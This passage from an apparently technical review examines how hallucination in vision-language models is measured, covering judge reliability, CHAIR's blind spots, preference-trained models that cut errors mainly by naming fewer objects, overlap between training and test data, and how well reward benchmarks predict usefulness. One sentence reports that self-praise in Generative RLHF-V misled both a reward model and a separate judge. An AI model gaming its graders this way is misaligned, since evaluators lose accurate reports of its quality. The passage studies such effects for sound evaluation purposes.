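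*RLHF-V* concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on this benchmark because the written information about each image was too incomplete. If the reference answer leaves out a red towel, for example, GPT-4 cannot verify a response that mentions one. The paper kept GPT-4's score for informativeness but had people count the hallucinations.

These human counts differ from the GPT-4 counts that Yu and colleagues later published for the same models. People found hallucinations in 52.1% of the answers from both Qwen-VL-Chat and the RLHF-V model. GPT-4 found them in 38.5% of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers and 51.0% of the RLHF-V model's. The two teams may have generated the answers separately, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

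*Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several hallucination benchmarks on 20 versions of nine open VLMs, with GPT-4o as the judge where one was needed. Across models, MMHal-Bench scores correlated at 0.75 with human ratings. When the researchers repeated the test with a different random seed, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. Reviewers found problems, such as unclear questions or wrong reference answers, in 21% of the items they sampled.

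A correlation of 0.75 is high enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but two versions of the same model could easily end up in the wrong order. With only 96 questions, a hallucination rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Yan and colleagues built a larger benchmark, HQH, with 4,000 questions and a simpler task for the judge. The judge first decides whether the main answer matches the reference, then counts any additional false claims. The results correlated at 0.96 with human ratings. Yan and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the test of its quality, but the improvement is plausible, since splitting a judgment into smaller ones also helped in RLAIF-V. Counting the additional claims also raises the measured hallucination rate. GLM-4V-9B gave a wrong main answer to 32% of the questions, but 42% of its responses contained a hallucination.

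### What object counting leaves out

CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, and lamps are not among them, so a model can invent a floor lamp without affecting its score. The score also doesn't change if the model misreads a clock or gives the wrong location for a bowl that is in the image.

Results from *RLHF-V* and Yu and colleagues show how much this matters. Both teams measured invented objects automatically in detailed descriptions of COCO images, and had people look for errors of every kind in a separate set of 146 responses. The table gives the relative reduction in the share of faulty responses, compared with each model before preference training:

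| Trained model | Starting model | Invented objects, counted automatically | Any error, marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12% | −1% |
| HA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27% | 20% |
| Silkie | Qwen-VL-Chat | 33% | 11% |
| RLHF-V | Muffin | 76% | 26% |
| RLAIF-V, self-labeled | OmniLMM | 77% | 32% |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81% | 34% |

People confirmed an improvement in five of the six cases, but it was always smaller than the automatic count suggested. Part of the difference comes from the test material, because about two thirds of the 146 responses answer MMHal-Bench questions, which mostly call for short answers. Differences in the types of error counted cannot explain all of the gap, because when people counted only errors about objects, the reduction for RLHF-V was 35%, less than half of the automatic figure.

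The two measures can also rank models differently. By the automatic count, the RLHF-V model invented objects in 12.2% of its descriptions, slightly less than GPT-4V's 13.6%. But people found errors in 55.5% of RLHF-V's responses, compared with 45.9% of GPT-4V's. GPT-4V also mentioned about twice as many objects per response.

Even the wording of the request can change the result. Yan and colleagues replaced "Describe the image" with "Provide a description of the image" on AMBER. One version of InstructBLIP then wrote descriptions averaging 10 words instead of 105, and its share of wrong object mentions fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. Another model, Otter, wrote longer descriptions and made more errors. POPE's yes/no questions had a similar weakness. When the researchers reversed the questions so that the correct answers changed, Qwen-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 50% because it answered "no" almost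 every time.

### Lower error rates from saying less

Suppose a picture contains 12 objects. Before training, a model mentions 10 different objects, of which 2 are wrong. After training, it mentions 4, all of them correct:

| | Wrong mentions | Objects in the picture that it names | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 73% |
| After | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 50% |

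The error rate has fallen to zero, but the model may see no better than before. It could have reached the same result by leaving out everything after the first four objects. F1 reflects the loss because it combines precision $P$, the share of mentions that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the picture's objects that the model names:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured this effect in four published models, all made by preference training of LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of them, CHAIR-DPO, learned from a reward based on CHAIR itself. Lee had each model describe 500 COCO images:

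| Model | Wrong mentions | Recall | F1 | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 76.9% | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 78.7% | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 76.5% | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.7% | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 84 |

All four models made fewer errors and named fewer of the objects. None had a statistically significant gain in F1, which Lee computed by counting each object once.

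Lee then asked how much of the improvement the original LLaVA could match just by stopping earlier. At every step, a language model gives a score to each possible next token, including a marker that ends the response. Adding a constant to the marker's score makes the model stop sooner. Lee raised this constant until LLaVA's recall matched that of a trained model, then compared their error rates. If $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$ is the ordinary difference in error rates and $\Delta_{\text{equal}}$ is the difference that remains at equal recall, the share that early stopping reproduces is

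$$s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{equal}}}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

RLAIF-V's improvement was 11.0 points, of which 4.25 remained at equal recall, so early stopping reproduced 61% of the improvement. The share was 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. HA-DPO's improvement was too small for a reliable estimate. On a second set of 500 COCO images, the three shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. On AMBER they varied more, from 20% for RLAIF-V to about 100% for CSR.

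The trained models do not lose recall by stopping early. RLAIF-V's descriptions were slightly longer than LLaVA's, so a comparison at equal length would not have revealed the problem. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR continue writing, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall on COCO, and at least 94% of the added object mentions repeated objects they had already named. LLaVA's descriptions included about half of the objects that these three models missed, so preference training had made the models leave out objects that LLaVA could name.

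Some of the improvement may still be real. RLAIF-V was still 4 to 5 points better at equal recall on both COCO sets, and its longer descriptions may contain correct details that recall doesn't measure. Lee tested only one older base model with one prompt and did not examine errors about attributes or relations.

A model can also be right to leave something out. *CHiP* (2025) describes a DPO variant that lowered object coverage on AMBER without making responses shorter. Its developers read the responses and found that the model tended to omit ambiguous or uncertain objects. This caution is useful if the model would otherwise have guessed, but a reader who cannot see the picture also loses the guesses that would have been right.

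The training data may explain some of the lost coverage. According to *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), when 12 different VLMs write the responses, the responses with fewer invented objects often come from models that write less. DPO then teaches the policy to write shorter responses and mention fewer objects. When the policy itself writes both responses in a pair, their lengths differ much less.

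The problem also occurs outside preference training. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that change only how a VLM chooses its words when it responds. For LLaVA-NeXT, the share of descriptions with a hallucination correlated at about 0.7 with the share of objects mentioned, on both COCO and AMBER. The trade-off is not inevitable, since two of the methods reduced hallucination on COCO without lowering the share of objects mentioned.

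Developers should therefore report object recall alongside a CHAIR result, and the benchmark's coverage score alongside an AMBER result. For MMHal-Bench, they should report the hallucination rate and informativeness separately, since the score combines the two. For POPE, they should report the share of "yes" answers. Lee found that RLAIF-V's accuracy on POPE was 3.4 to 5.6 points below LLaVA's, and that LLaVA's accuracy fell by nearly as much when it was made to answer "yes" as rarely as RLAIF-V did.

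### When the annotator and the grader share a standard

If the same model labels the training data and grades the result, the policy may learn to match that model's judgments, including its mistakes. The risk is similar when the labeler and grader are related models, or when the same measure is used for both labeling and grading.

CHAIR-DPO was trained on feedback from CHAIR, which may have inflated its results on COCO. If so, its improvement should shrink more on AMBER than that of a model trained on other feedback. In Lee's results, CHAIR-DPO reduced the share of wrong mentions by 73% on COCO and 58% on AMBER, while RLAIF-V reduced it by 76% and 59%. The two improvements shrank by nearly the same amount, which gives no sign of inflation. But both benchmarks count only invented objects, so this comparison cannot show whether CHAIR-DPO neglected other kinds of error.

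For Silkie, GPT-4V labeled the training pairs, and the closely related GPT-4 graded the answers on MMHal-Bench. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the share of answers in which GPT-4 found hallucinations was 6.2 percentage points lower for Silkie than for Qwen-VL-Chat. The share of the 146 responses in which people found errors was 6.9 points lower. Here too, the human evaluation supports the automatic one, although the samples are too small to reveal a moderate bias.

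In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues used LLaVA-NeXT to label the training pairs and a different model, GPT-4, to grade the trained model on RefoMB, a benchmark with a thorough written description of every image. These descriptions address the lack of information that had troubled RLHF-V's developers, and GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts 96% of the time. The trained model's trustworthiness score rose from 36.9% to 47.2%.

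Separate models are not always enough, since the self-praise in *Generative RLHF-V* misled both the reward model and the separate judge.

Overlap between training and test data is easier to measure. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs they used overlap with RLAIF-V's training data. On those pairs, reward models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had not trained on it. On the remaining pairs, the advantage disappeared. The overlap also changed the ranking of two reward models. The one trained on RLAIF-V scored 73.5% on the full benchmark, against 70.9% for one trained on altered captions, but on the pairs without overlap it scored 72.7% against 74.7%.

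### Choosing a reward model by its rank

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on these benchmarks. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues tested how well that accuracy predicts usefulness. For this test, they left Qwen3-VL unchanged and trained only the small linear scoring layer, called a head.

Two heads were each trained on 15,000 pairs of a web caption and an altered copy. One head learned from alterations that lowered the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, and the other learned from alterations that did not. On five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the heads were almost tied, at 60.3% and 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions, the first was right 78.4% of the time and the second 72.0%. On reasoning questions, the second was ahead, with 63.4% to the first's 56.8%.

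The split makes the reason for this difference look clearer than it is. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, and the captions averaged 150 words, so in 43% of all pairs the alteration came after the part CLIP reads. The second head may have learned more from late alterations than from subtle ones. Whatever the reason, the difference was visible in a separate hallucination score but not in the overall score.

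In the next experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues retrained a head on 3,462 pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the policies it would later have to judge. CHAIR identified the incorrect captions, and known answers served the same purpose for questions. Two VLMs then wrote 16 captions for each image, and the head chose one. The table gives averages over both models and two sets of 500 prompts:

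| Choice of caption | Selector's accuracy on VL-RewardBench | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| The model's default caption | – | 37.1% |
| Random choice among 16 | – | 39.1% |
| 8B head trained on altered captions | 68.2% | 39.7% |
| Retrained 2B head | 61.5% | 32.1% |
| Perfect choice by CHAIR | – | 7.7% |

The head with the better benchmark score chose captions no better than chance, while the retrained head reduced the error rate by 5 points compared with the default captions. This gain came from selecting among captions, because the policies did not change. The labels and the final measurement also both came from CHAIR, and the researchers acknowledge that the chosen captions may be less informative.

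According to the abstract, the retrained head scored lower on every reward benchmark, but the detailed results are mixed. On the reasoning part of a third benchmark, MMRB2, the retrained head scored 54.0%, while the original head scored 53.3%. With the 4B version of Qwen3-VL, a head retrained the same way scored slightly higher than the original on VL-RewardBench.

Li, Fan and colleagues also used DPO to train a 2B policy on three sets of its own answers. The effect of the labels depended on the measure:

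| Source of the pairs | Captions with an invented object | Object mentions that were wrong | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 |
| Random choice | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 |
| 8B head trained on altered captions | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 |
| CHAIR and known answers | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 |

The 8B head looks best by the first measure, but its policy also produced shorter captions. The pairs labeled with CHAIR and known answers did best by the second measure. The researchers conclude they have not yet shown that the choice of labels matters in this kind of training.

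There is also evidence in favor of reward benchmarks. VL-RewardBench reports a correlation above 0.9 between a judge's benchmark accuracy and its success at choosing answers to MMMU-Pro's exam questions. The judges tested write out their verdicts, and exam questions have definite answers, so the result may not apply to reward heads that score captions. A benchmark can also separate good judges from poor ones without reliably ranking two with nearly equal scores.

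The rankings are useful for shortlisting reward models, which developers can then compare on the category closest to the intended task. They can also have each candidate choose among responses from their own policy and ask people to check the choices. If the reward model is meant for training, they can compare a short training run on its preferences with a control run on randomly labeled pairs to see whether its preferences add anything.

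### What a careful evaluation would check

The first comparison should be with the starting model at equal recall. When a model always picks the most likely next word, stopping it earlier only cuts off the end of the same text, so one set of descriptions from the starting model is enough to calculate its error rate and recall at every earlier stopping point.

People should mark every kind of error and any important omissions, without knowing which model wrote each response. The sample needs to be much larger than usual for this field. With 146 responses, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and reducing that to 3 points takes roughly 1,000 responses. Small differences are easier to detect when both models answer the same questions.

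If an AI model does the grading, it should come from a different model family than the annotator and be given a detailed, human-checked description of each image. Evaluators should measure how often the grader agrees with people about responses from each model they are comparing, including the trained one, which may make new kinds of errors. They should also remove any test images that also appear in the preference data.

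Researchers should repeat the tests with reworded prompts and rerun the training with different random seeds. To find out whether the feedback caused an improvement, they also need two control models trained on the same images, one using response pairs with random preference labels and the other using ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses.
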